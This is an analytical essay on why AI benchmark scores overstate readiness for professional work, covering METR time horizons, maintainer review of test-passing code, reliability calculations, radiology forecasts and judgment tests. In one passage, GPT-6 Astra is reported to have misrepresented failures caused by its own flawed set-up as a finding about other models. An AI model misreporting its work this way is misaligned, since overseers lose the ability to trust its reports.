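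Counts of finished code have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure how good or concise the code is. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies at least a doubling of researchers' output, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, and found that on a growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours unaided, though AI models made those time estimates. Together with what developers told METR, this evidence makes it likely that AI now speeds up many developers, but by an unknown amount.

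### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a fix, and automatic tests decide whether it works. In an actual project, a maintainer also has to accept the fix before it becomes part of the code.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68 per cent of them this time.

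METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 per cent of its fixes accepted would score 50 per cent. Even then, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the difference would have been 35 points, and METR would have blamed the models for disagreements that also affect human work.

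Maintainers rejected fixes for three main reasons:

- **Code quality.** The fix was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere.** The fix broke another part of the program.
- **Core function.** The fix didn't properly solve the problem, although it had passed the tests.

Poor style makes a program harder to maintain, but a developer can usually tidy it up. The other two problems are worse because the test results were falsely reassuring. In the more recent Claude models, most of the improvement came from serious failures being replaced by complaints about quality, and then from a drop in those complaints. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

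The models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable fixes. All five models are now old. METR found some signs that test scores were rising faster than acceptance by maintainers, but these largely disappeared when it looked only at models that were the best available at release.

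### Do automatic checks make engineering easier for AI?

Many people expect AI to master engineering sooner than medicine or law because computers can check much of the work. During training, a developer can reward a model for every attempt that passes these checks. At work, the model can run the checks itself, see what failed and try again. By contrast, no program can immediately tell a doctor whether she forgot to ask an important question.

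Evidence from software partly supports this view. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes how training on tasks that can be checked automatically has driven progress in coding and mathematics. When METR had models design new tests of AI, which can't be checked automatically, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

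Han and colleagues report that the best AI agent beat the baseline design on 46 of 47 optimisation tasks in Frontier-Eng, a physical engineering benchmark built on simulators. This result fits the idea that models do well when a program can measure success, though the baselines may have been easy to beat.

PLE is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. Programs can check most of the requirements in its co-authored tasks, yet the best model still broke at least one hard constraint in more than half of its designs. The tests in each profession have different numbers of requirements and different rules, so PLE's 41.3 per cent doesn't show that engineering is easier than medicine or law, where the best all-criteria pass rates were 29.4 per cent and 27.1 per cent.

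Checks also cover only what someone thought to specify. The maintainers rejected working code for reasons that the tests didn't cover, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Likewise, a roof beam that can't carry the drifting snow would pass a simulation with a load of 10 kilonewtons per metre. Automatic checks make engineering easier for AI once an engineer has chosen the right loads, codes and site conditions, but choosing them is a large part of the engineer's job.

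### From software to bridges

Software developers can test a change within minutes, release it to a few users and undo it if something goes wrong. Engineers can't build a bridge this way, and in a power system, a wrong setting on the device that disconnects a damaged line may go unnoticed until the line is damaged. The gains developers get from quick trial and error will therefore carry over much more to drawings and calculations, where mistakes are still easy to correct, than to decisions that nobody can test before construction.

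Licensed engineering has some protections that many software projects lack. A second engineer usually checks important calculations, and local officials may review the plans. As with legal drafts, the time AI saves will depend on how long its work takes to check. Because the developers mistakenly believed they were working faster, engineering firms should time the work before relying on their staff's impressions.

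Experience is a poor substitute for those checks because structures can take so long to fail. Suppose an AI system designs roofs that will collapse in a snowstorm that comes once every 50 years on average. The chance of such a storm is about 2 per cent a year, so roughly 90 per cent of the roofs would still be standing after five years (0.98⁵). If a firm had built ten of them, far enough apart to have separate weather, it would have about a one in three chance of seeing no collapses in that time.

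## How does the gap distort forecasts of deployment?

Forecasters who predict job changes directly from exam scores tend to expect AI to take over professional work too early, because they leave out most of what has to happen in between. Those who rely on studies of AI's weaknesses can expect it too late, because the studies often take a year or more to appear and newer models may have overcome the weaknesses by then.

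### From a test score to everyday use

Before a hospital, law firm or engineering practice routinely hands a job to an AI model, six things usually have to happen:

1. The model scores well on exam-style questions.
2. It can do the whole task, including finding the facts.
3. It succeeds often enough for the job. A success rate of 80 per cent may be fine for a draft that someone will check, but not for approving a bridge.
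4. It fits the way people work, so that its advice arrives in time and they act on it.
5. The law allows it to do the job, and someone accepts liability for its mistakes.
6. People choose to use it.

An exam-based forecast goes straight from the first item on this list to the last, skipping steps that can take a long time. The model with the highest pass rate on KlinikeBench diagnosed nine in ten simulated patients correctly but did everything required for only three in ten. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, the AI's red alerts were mostly sound, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them.

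A forecaster could allow for the missing steps by giving each one a probability. Suppose whole-task ability, reliability, a workable routine and legal permission each have a 50 per cent chance of being in place by 2030. If the four are independent, the chance of having them all is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If they always arrive together, it is 50 per cent. The true figure is probably in between, because a more reliable model is easier to insure and gives firms more reason to reorganise around it.

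People can also use AI without an institution's approval. A patient can ask a chatbot about her headache without a hospital's permission, and someone who can't afford a lawyer can draft a claim with AI whatever the local bar thinks. People may therefore rely on AI for a task before it is ready, as the invented citations in court filings showed.

### Hinton's prediction about radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Neural networks had recently become very good at recognising images, and Hinton based his forecast for the whole profession on that one skill.

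The ten years have now passed, and the latest figures show demand for radiologists rising. Steve Lohr reported in the New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places that year. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48 per cent more than in 2015.

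There are several explanations, and they concern different steps between a score and use:

- Many of the models could detect only one kind of problem, and Mousa reports that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model moves to a new hospital.
- Radiologists do much more than read scans. In one study that Mousa cites, they spent only 36 per cent of their time on it. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients and supervise scans.
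- Some malpractice policies don't cover a diagnosis that software makes without a doctor.
- Doctors order more scans when scanning gets faster and cheaper, and an ageing population needs more of them anyway.

The second and last of these could together cancel out the effect of a large improvement in AI on the number of radiologists needed. If AI halved the time radiologists spend reading scans, and reading takes up 36 per cent of their work, each scan would need 18 per cent less of their time overall. Hospitals would then need more radiologists if the number of scans rose by more than 22 per cent (1/0.82 = 1.22).

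The employment figures can't show which explanation matters more, but the two have different implications for current models. If the main obstacle was that each model could do only one thing, a general model that reads any scan could quickly reduce demand for radiologists. If it was liability, a better model would change little until insurers and regulators responded.

Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Sweden's MASAI trial, which Lång and colleagues described in 2023, gives this some support. Radiologists who used AI to sort mammograms did 44 per cent fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. So AI has taken over some of the work of reading scans without replacing radiologists.

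American radiologists train for at least five years after medical school. If programmes had acted on the prediction and stopped admitting people in 2017, hospitals would have started to run out of new radiologists in 2022 and would have needed at least five years to recover.

### How much longer high reliability takes

Many current forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on mostly software tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

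But few employers would give a 27-hour job to someone who fails half the time. METR (2026) models the chance of success on a task of length t as:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b is the slope, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging gives the longest task that a model completes with reliability q:

t = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/b)

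If h, the 50 per cent horizon, is 27 hours and b is 1, a model is 80 per cent reliable on tasks of up to 6.75 hours (27 × 0.25), but 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes (27 hours ÷ 99). For the model to be 99 per cent reliable on 27-hour tasks, its 50 per cent horizon would have to be 99 times as long. That takes 6.6 doublings, or about 24 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months.

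A slope of 1 may be too steep. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, its top model in March 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent reliability and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 per cent, which implies a slope of about 0.6. In the table, the wait is the time until a model reaches the given reliability on 27-hour tasks.

| Reliability | Longest task (b = 1) | Wait (b = 1) | Longest task (b = 0.6) | Wait (b = 0.6) |
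|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | none | 27 hours | none |
| 80% | 6 h 45 min | 7 months | 2 h 41 min | 12 months |
| 90% | 3 hours | 11 months | 42 minutes | 19 months |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 24 months | 46 seconds | 40 months |

Many jobs don't need 99 per cent reliability, because the people who do them now also make mistakes. If AI saves an amount S on each task and a failure costs C, using it without a human check is worthwhile when:

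q > (human reliability) − S/C

Suppose an engineer gets a certain kind of calculation right 97 per cent of the time, AI would save $200 per calculation, and a mistake costs $20,000. The model then needs to be right 96 per cent of the time, which on 27-hour tasks would mean a wait of 16 to 28 months, depending on the slope. If a mistake costs only $1,000, the model needs to be right 77 per cent of the time, and the wait falls to 6 to 10 months. On these assumptions, AI would take over low-stakes work about 10 to 17 months before high-stakes work of the same length.

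### What could make the calculation wrong

The slope is hard to measure because it depends heavily on results from very easy tasks. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. Its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the best-fitting curve much steeper. METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. That shared slope is about 0.84, which implies a wait of 28 months for 99 per cent reliability. All of these slopes come from an older set of tasks than the one behind the 27-hour horizon, so the right slope could differ from all of them.

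Nobody has measured a 99 per cent horizon. METR doesn't publish one because it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. A model might also fail at random on some tasks, however easy they are. If that happens on 0.5 per cent of tasks, the 16 minutes in the table becomes 8. If it happens on more than 1 per cent, the model can't be 99 per cent reliable at any task length.

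Errors in the horizon itself matter less than one might expect. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and had estimated the times for the rest. The forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, that is about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis.

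Assuming that the doubling will continue is riskier. A model that was 99 per cent reliable on 27-hour tasks would have a 50 per cent horizon of about 2,700 hours with a slope of 1, or more than a year of full-time work. With a slope of 0.6, it would be 57,000 hours, or about 27 years. METR's older set has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why much longer tasks should follow the trend so far. Those tasks could include another easy stretch or an unusually hard one.

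The formula also does not distinguish between a model that has an even chance on every task and one that always succeeds on half of them. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83 per cent of sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent.

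Retrying is less useful when a model consistently passes some tasks and consistently fails others. If every attempt had an even chance of success, a model would succeed at least once in three attempts on 87.5 per cent of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and an even chance on the mixed third of tasks, it would do so on only 62.5 per cent. But a firm that can tell which tasks a model always gets right can hand those over now, long before the average success rate reaches 99 per cent.

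### Outside software

METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, computer use would reach a given horizon 19 to 24 months later than those tasks. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. At that pace, the 6.6 doublings from 50 to 99 per cent reliability would take 11 years instead of two.

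It is unclear which of these cases professional work will resemble. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. It warns that other fields may not have seen the same acceleration.

Task length may not be the right measure of difficulty. A doctor can often finish a consultation in 15 minutes, far less than 27 hours, yet the best models still omit something from most simulated consultations. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study of a broad range of economically useful tasks, in which the time people needed for a task was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed at it.

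A gap also exists within software companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their own work. One extrapolation gave the best models of September 2026 a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes those figures about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

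Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, which is much more optimistic than METR's measurements. METR's 27 hours is for 50 per cent reliability, and at 80 per cent the formula gives roughly 2.7 to 6.75 hours, only 13 to 34 times OpenAI's figure. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. Even so, a tenfold difference between test tasks and everyday work at the same kind of company would mean a delay of about a year at the current pace.

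### Successive models on the same tests

To forecast when the gap will close, it helps to know how quickly new models improve on the same test. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can do everyday work on a computer, OpenAI reports 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6 per cent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra also took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

That is clear progress, but the success rate is still far from 99 per cent. The odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) rose from 1.9 to 2.65, a factor of about 1.4. If each new generation raised the odds by the same factor, reaching 99 per cent would take about 11 more generations. This is only a rough estimate, because progress could speed up or slow down and some of the tasks may be faulty.

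Progress has been much faster on other tasks. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on the same set of public AI research tasks. On the four that Opus 4.5 hadn't already mastered, its success rates were 0, 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, scored 100, 100, 86 and 100 per cent. Leaving out the mastered tasks exaggerates the improvement, but it is still very large. In these tasks, a model has to improve something measurable, such as a program's speed, so it can keep testing its own work.

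Newer models can also help people more. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours trying to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study covered only one task, and again it was one where a computer could measure success.

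In medicine, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than Opus 5 at passing whole consultations on KlinikeBench. The best published score on Harvey's legal benchmark rose almost fourfold in six months, though the testing set-up also changed. The gap is closing at different speeds in different professions, so a forecast for one shouldn't assume the rate of progress seen in another.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

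Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it.

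The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on ones that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the set-up first.

The 65 per cent leaves out one success. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch has now partly automated that job. A test that drops each task once AI can do it will keep showing failures even as AI takes over more of the work, and forecasters who look only at the average would miss that change.

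*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. None met Epoch's standard for employees. This is strong evidence that a leading benchmark score doesn't imply readiness, at least for research and communication work. Epoch is a small organisation whose staff don't need a licence, so its results can't show when models will be deployed to do the work of doctors or engineers.

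### Forecasts that were too slow

Evidence of a gap goes out of date quickly. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 32-fold in 18 months, so a study of an 18-month-old model is weak evidence about how current models perform on that kind of task. The trial in which AI slowed down experienced developers ran in early 2025, and newer tools probably speed such developers up.

A forecaster who tracks only flawless work might also see little sign of a model's steady improvement until the model is almost ready. On a job with ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 90 per cent of the time does the whole job correctly 35 per cent of the time. If it improves to 99 per cent on each requirement, it does the whole job correctly 90 per cent of the time.

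Forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proved hard to correct. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

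The November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast, though METR had moved to harder tasks by then and the same models might have scored higher on the old ones. The estimate that changed her mind was also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One surprising result was a reason to widen her forecast, but probably not to quadruple it.

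Cotra's other argument for expecting rapid change is that a project that would take one person months usually breaks down into smaller pieces. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might so handle much larger projects by dividing the work between copies of itself. She thinks this probably won't work completely, because splitting up a six-month project so precisely could itself take two months.

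### Slow adoption or rapid automation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from the adoption of those products by people and organisations. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

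Radiology and Penda's clinics support this view. However, hospitals and law firms already have the computers to run a new model, so they may adapt faster than factories did. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote before the past year's rapid progress, but Kapoor hasn't changed his mind about judgment. Newsroom America reports that he told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's new open-ended tasks.

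The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. METR's own evidence is more mixed. Its estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's latest models, could fully automate AI research.

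In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress is good evidence that AI will improve at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but weaker evidence that it will improve at interviewing patients or negotiating with a client's landlord.

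The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, AI would rapidly improve itself until it was better than any human expert. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

These forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because they predict different events. Patel's 2030 date is for ability, while Erdil's 2040 date is for AI being able to take over all the work. Someone could consistently believe both that AI will match the best doctors by 2030 and that most patients will still see a human doctor in 2040.

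The main disagreement is about whether faster AI research would speed up everything that follows it. An AI company can use its own models without a licence and can usually undo a failed experiment, so it skips most of the steps that would delay a hospital. If automated research halved the doubling time to 1.8 months, the wait for 99 per cent reliability on 27-hour tasks would fall from 24–40 months to 12–20 months. Better models might also help hospitals redesign their routines and give insurers the evidence they need. But a two-year follow-up of patients would still take two years, and legislators would still have to agree on who pays when an AI doctor is wrong.

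## Which measurements would capture judgment better?

Several kinds of test measure context-dependent judgment better than a licensing exam does, but the quick ones cover only parts of it and the most informative can take years. A developer can run a written test on a new model in an afternoon. A randomised trial can show whether the model helps patients, but by the time the results appear, a newer model has usually replaced the one tested.

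### Script concordance tests

Medical educators designed the script concordance test to assess how people reason when the facts don't settle the matter. In an example from *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018), a 63-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. A candidate who suspects a brain abscess learns that the patient had dental work a month ago, then rates how this changes the chance of an abscess, from −2 (ruled out or nearly so) to +2 (certain or nearly so), with 0 for no change.

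A panel of experienced doctors answers the same questions, and their answers set the marks. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, recommend about 15 panel members for an important exam. The credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose the 15 experts answer one question like this:

| Answer | Experts | Credit |
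|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| +1 | 9 | 9/9 = 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| −1 or −2 | 0 | 0 |

Writers of an ordinary exam would discard this question because the experts disagree. But Fournier and colleagues cite evidence that questions with some disagreement better distinguish experienced candidates from inexperienced ones.

The experts would average only 0.75 on this question ((9 × 1 + 4 × 0.44 + 2 × 0.22) / 15), so 100 per cent is not a realistic target. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports results for 155 people, with specialists averaging 77 per cent, residents 71 and students 52. The test is less good at distinguishing between people with similar levels of training. In *Assessment of Emergency Medicine Residents’ Clinical Reasoning*, senior doctors outscored most residents, but scores did not differ significantly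 between residents in different years of training.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave ten AI models 750 questions from ten script concordance tests. They compared the models' scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 senior doctors who had taken the tests. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1. Models matched or beat the students on several of the tests, but none reached the level of senior residents or senior doctors.

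A score of 67.8 is far below the 90 per cent that models get on medical exams. It is much closer to the 77 per cent that specialists averaged in radiation oncology, although that test had different questions.

The models lost marks partly by choosing −2 and +2 too often, which McCoy and colleagues interpret as overconfidence. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the models used the scale. A doctor who becomes too sure of the right diagnosis usually does less damage than one who abandons it, but in the example above, a model that answered +2 would have lost more than three-quarters of the mark despite moving in the right direction.

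*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairer penalty, which grows with the distance between the model's answer and the doctors'. It presents 194 cases written from real emergency department notes and reveals the evidence in stages. Seven of the eight models tested scored between 0.65 and 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also ranked the possible diagnoses. By the final stage, the best model's rankings correlated at 0.63 with the doctors' consensus, while the rankings of two doctors working separately correlated at 0.77 with each other. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

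### Is agreement with experts the right standard?

Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, objects that the experts' most popular answer isn't necessarily the right one. The experts don't have to explain their choices, and a candidate who sides with a minority of them loses marks without learning why. Two doctors might also agree that a patient now has a 10 per cent chance of having an illness, yet disagree about whether that counts as "almost ruled out". Custers would use the test for teaching but not for exams that decide someone's career.

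Another problem with using a panel to score AI is that a model can't get credit for being better than the panel. If a new study showed that recent dental work hardly affects the chance of an abscess, a model that took this into account would score lower than doctors who didn't. Where hospitals have the data, test writers could instead score answers against how often patients with a given finding turned out to have the illness. Where they don't, a panel is probably the best available standard, provided the test's owners publish how well the panel members agree. Epoch AI describes a similar practice for a test of how well models judge arguments. The test's creators estimate that even the best possible model would reach a correlation of only about 0.85 with the human ratings, because the raters disagree among themselves.

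Candidates can also exploit the scoring. Lubarsky and colleagues calculated that someone who answered 0 to every question would have scored between 52 and 53 per cent on three real tests, compared with 36 to 43 for random guessing. The all-0 score is about what students averaged in radiation oncology and what Gemini 2.5 Pro scored on McCoy's questions. Lubarsky and colleagues suggest limiting questions whose most popular answer is 0 to less than a tenth of the test. But recognising that a fact is irrelevant is part of good judgment, and under that limit a developer could train a model never to answer 0.

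A script concordance test gives the candidate both the suspected illness and the new fact. Even a perfect one would therefore leave out the first part of judgment, which is working out what to suspect and what to ask, such as whether the patient has been to the dentist.

### Withholding facts and weighting errors by harm

A test can check whether a model looks for missing facts by using three versions of each case. The first is complete, the second lacks a fact that would change the decision, and the third lacks one that wouldn't. The model can answer, ask a question or refer the case to someone else. A good model asks for the missing fact in the second version and answers without asking in the third. Without the third version, a model could get full marks by asking for every missing fact, whether or not it mattered.

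Developers are starting to work on this skill. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and illustrated the claim with examples of everyday tasks. A test with all three versions could measure how often the model fails to ask, which can't be determined from those examples.

The marks can then reflect the expected harm of each choice. In the earlier clinic example, 1 in 100 patients with a new headache has a bleed around the brain, and the pain starts suddenly in 90 per cent of bleeds but 10 per cent of other headaches. An unnecessary trip to hospital might count as 1 unit of harm, a missed bleed as 200 and the time taken to ask a question as 0.05.

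| Decision | Expected harm per patient | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how the pain started, and send only sudden cases to hospital | 0.35 | 1 |
| Send to hospital without asking | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Send home without asking | 2.00 | 0 |

Sending everyone home misses every bleed, for an expected loss of 2 (0.01 × 200). Sending everyone to hospital makes 99 trips in 100 unnecessary. Asking first has an expected loss of 0.349, made up of 0.05 for the question, 0.099 for unnecessary trips and 0.2 for bleeds that start slowly. Marks rise evenly from the worst choice to the best.

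The scores depend heavily on how much worse a missed bleed is than a wasted trip. If it is only 20 times as bad, sending everyone home has an expected harm of 0.2, close to the 0.17 for asking. The test's owners should therefore publish results for several ratios. If a model ranks first at every reasonable ratio, its rank doesn't depend on which one people prefer.

A test also needs many cases to measure rare but disastrous errors. If a model misses none of n emergencies, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A perfect record on 30 emergencies is therefore consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10 per cent, and lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 emergencies without a miss.

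Test designers could also ask a model how confident it is in each answer, since a hospital might want to send only doubtful cases to a doctor. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on the hardest tests, but often underconfident on easy ones. A hospital that relied on a model's stated confidence would send doctors too many simple cases and too few difficult ones.

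### Work samples

Employers often judge applicants by giving them a piece of the job to do. The broadest test of this kind for AI is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a typical task takes them about seven hours. Other professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. In the first results, on 220 of the tasks, graders judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

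Arora (2025) reports in *GDPVAL* that GPT-5.2 had a win rate of 70.9 per cent by December 2025. More recent rankings mostly compare models with one another. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the same 220 tasks but gives models chess-style ratings based on comparisons between them. In June 2026, it ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, at 1,890. That rating means the model usually beat other models, but it doesn't show that the model would beat a lawyer. The table of professional results that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra in September doesn't include GDPval.

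A win rate can be used to estimate how much time a model saves. If an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the job whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, w the win rate and H the time an expert needs to do the job alone. Patwardhan and colleagues measured an average of 109 minutes for R and 404 minutes for H. With GPT-5's win rate of 39 per cent, the job takes about 360 minutes, which is 11 per cent less than without AI. With GPT-5.2's 70.9 per cent and the same times, it would take about 230 minutes. Using the model wastes time if the win rate is below roughly 27 per cent (109/404), and GPT-4o's was 12.5 per cent.

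The formula assumes that the reviewer notices all bad work, and it leaves out the harm a disastrous error could do. To learn more about that harm, Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. They rated about 3 per cent of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and about another 26 per cent bad, meaning unfit for use but not dangerous. Most often, they judged the work usable but not as good as the human version. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61 per cent of its comparisons, catastrophic losses made up no more than about 2 per cent of all its work. The professionals didn't rate the human work this way, so there is no human rate to compare with that figure.

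GDPval's main limitation as a test of judgment is that its instructions supply all the context the model needs for the job. The model also has only one attempt and can't ask questions. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of removing context by cutting the instructions to 42 per cent of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find a number in the files. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. A professional would probably also do worse with a vaguer brief, but she could ask the client for the missing details.

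APEX, created by Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI projects, covers fewer jobs. It has 400 tasks, 100 each for investment bankers, management consultants, lawyers at large firms and primary care doctors (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Productivity Index*). Each task comes with about four documents and a list of about 15 yes-or-no criteria. In November 2025 GPT-5 came first, meeting 67.0 per cent of the criteria overall, 77.9 per cent in law and 65.5 per cent in medicine. These scores give partial credit, so they can't be compared with pass rates on Harvey's legal benchmark, where an answer must meet every criterion to pass.

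Professionals wrote the APEX criteria, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the ten models tested, marks the answers. Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. On a separate set of 100 public tasks, GPT-5's score was almost unchanged at 65.7 per cent, while GPT-5.1's fell from 59.4 to 48.2 per cent. APEX has no human score for comparison, and, as in GDPval, someone has already chosen the documents the model needs.

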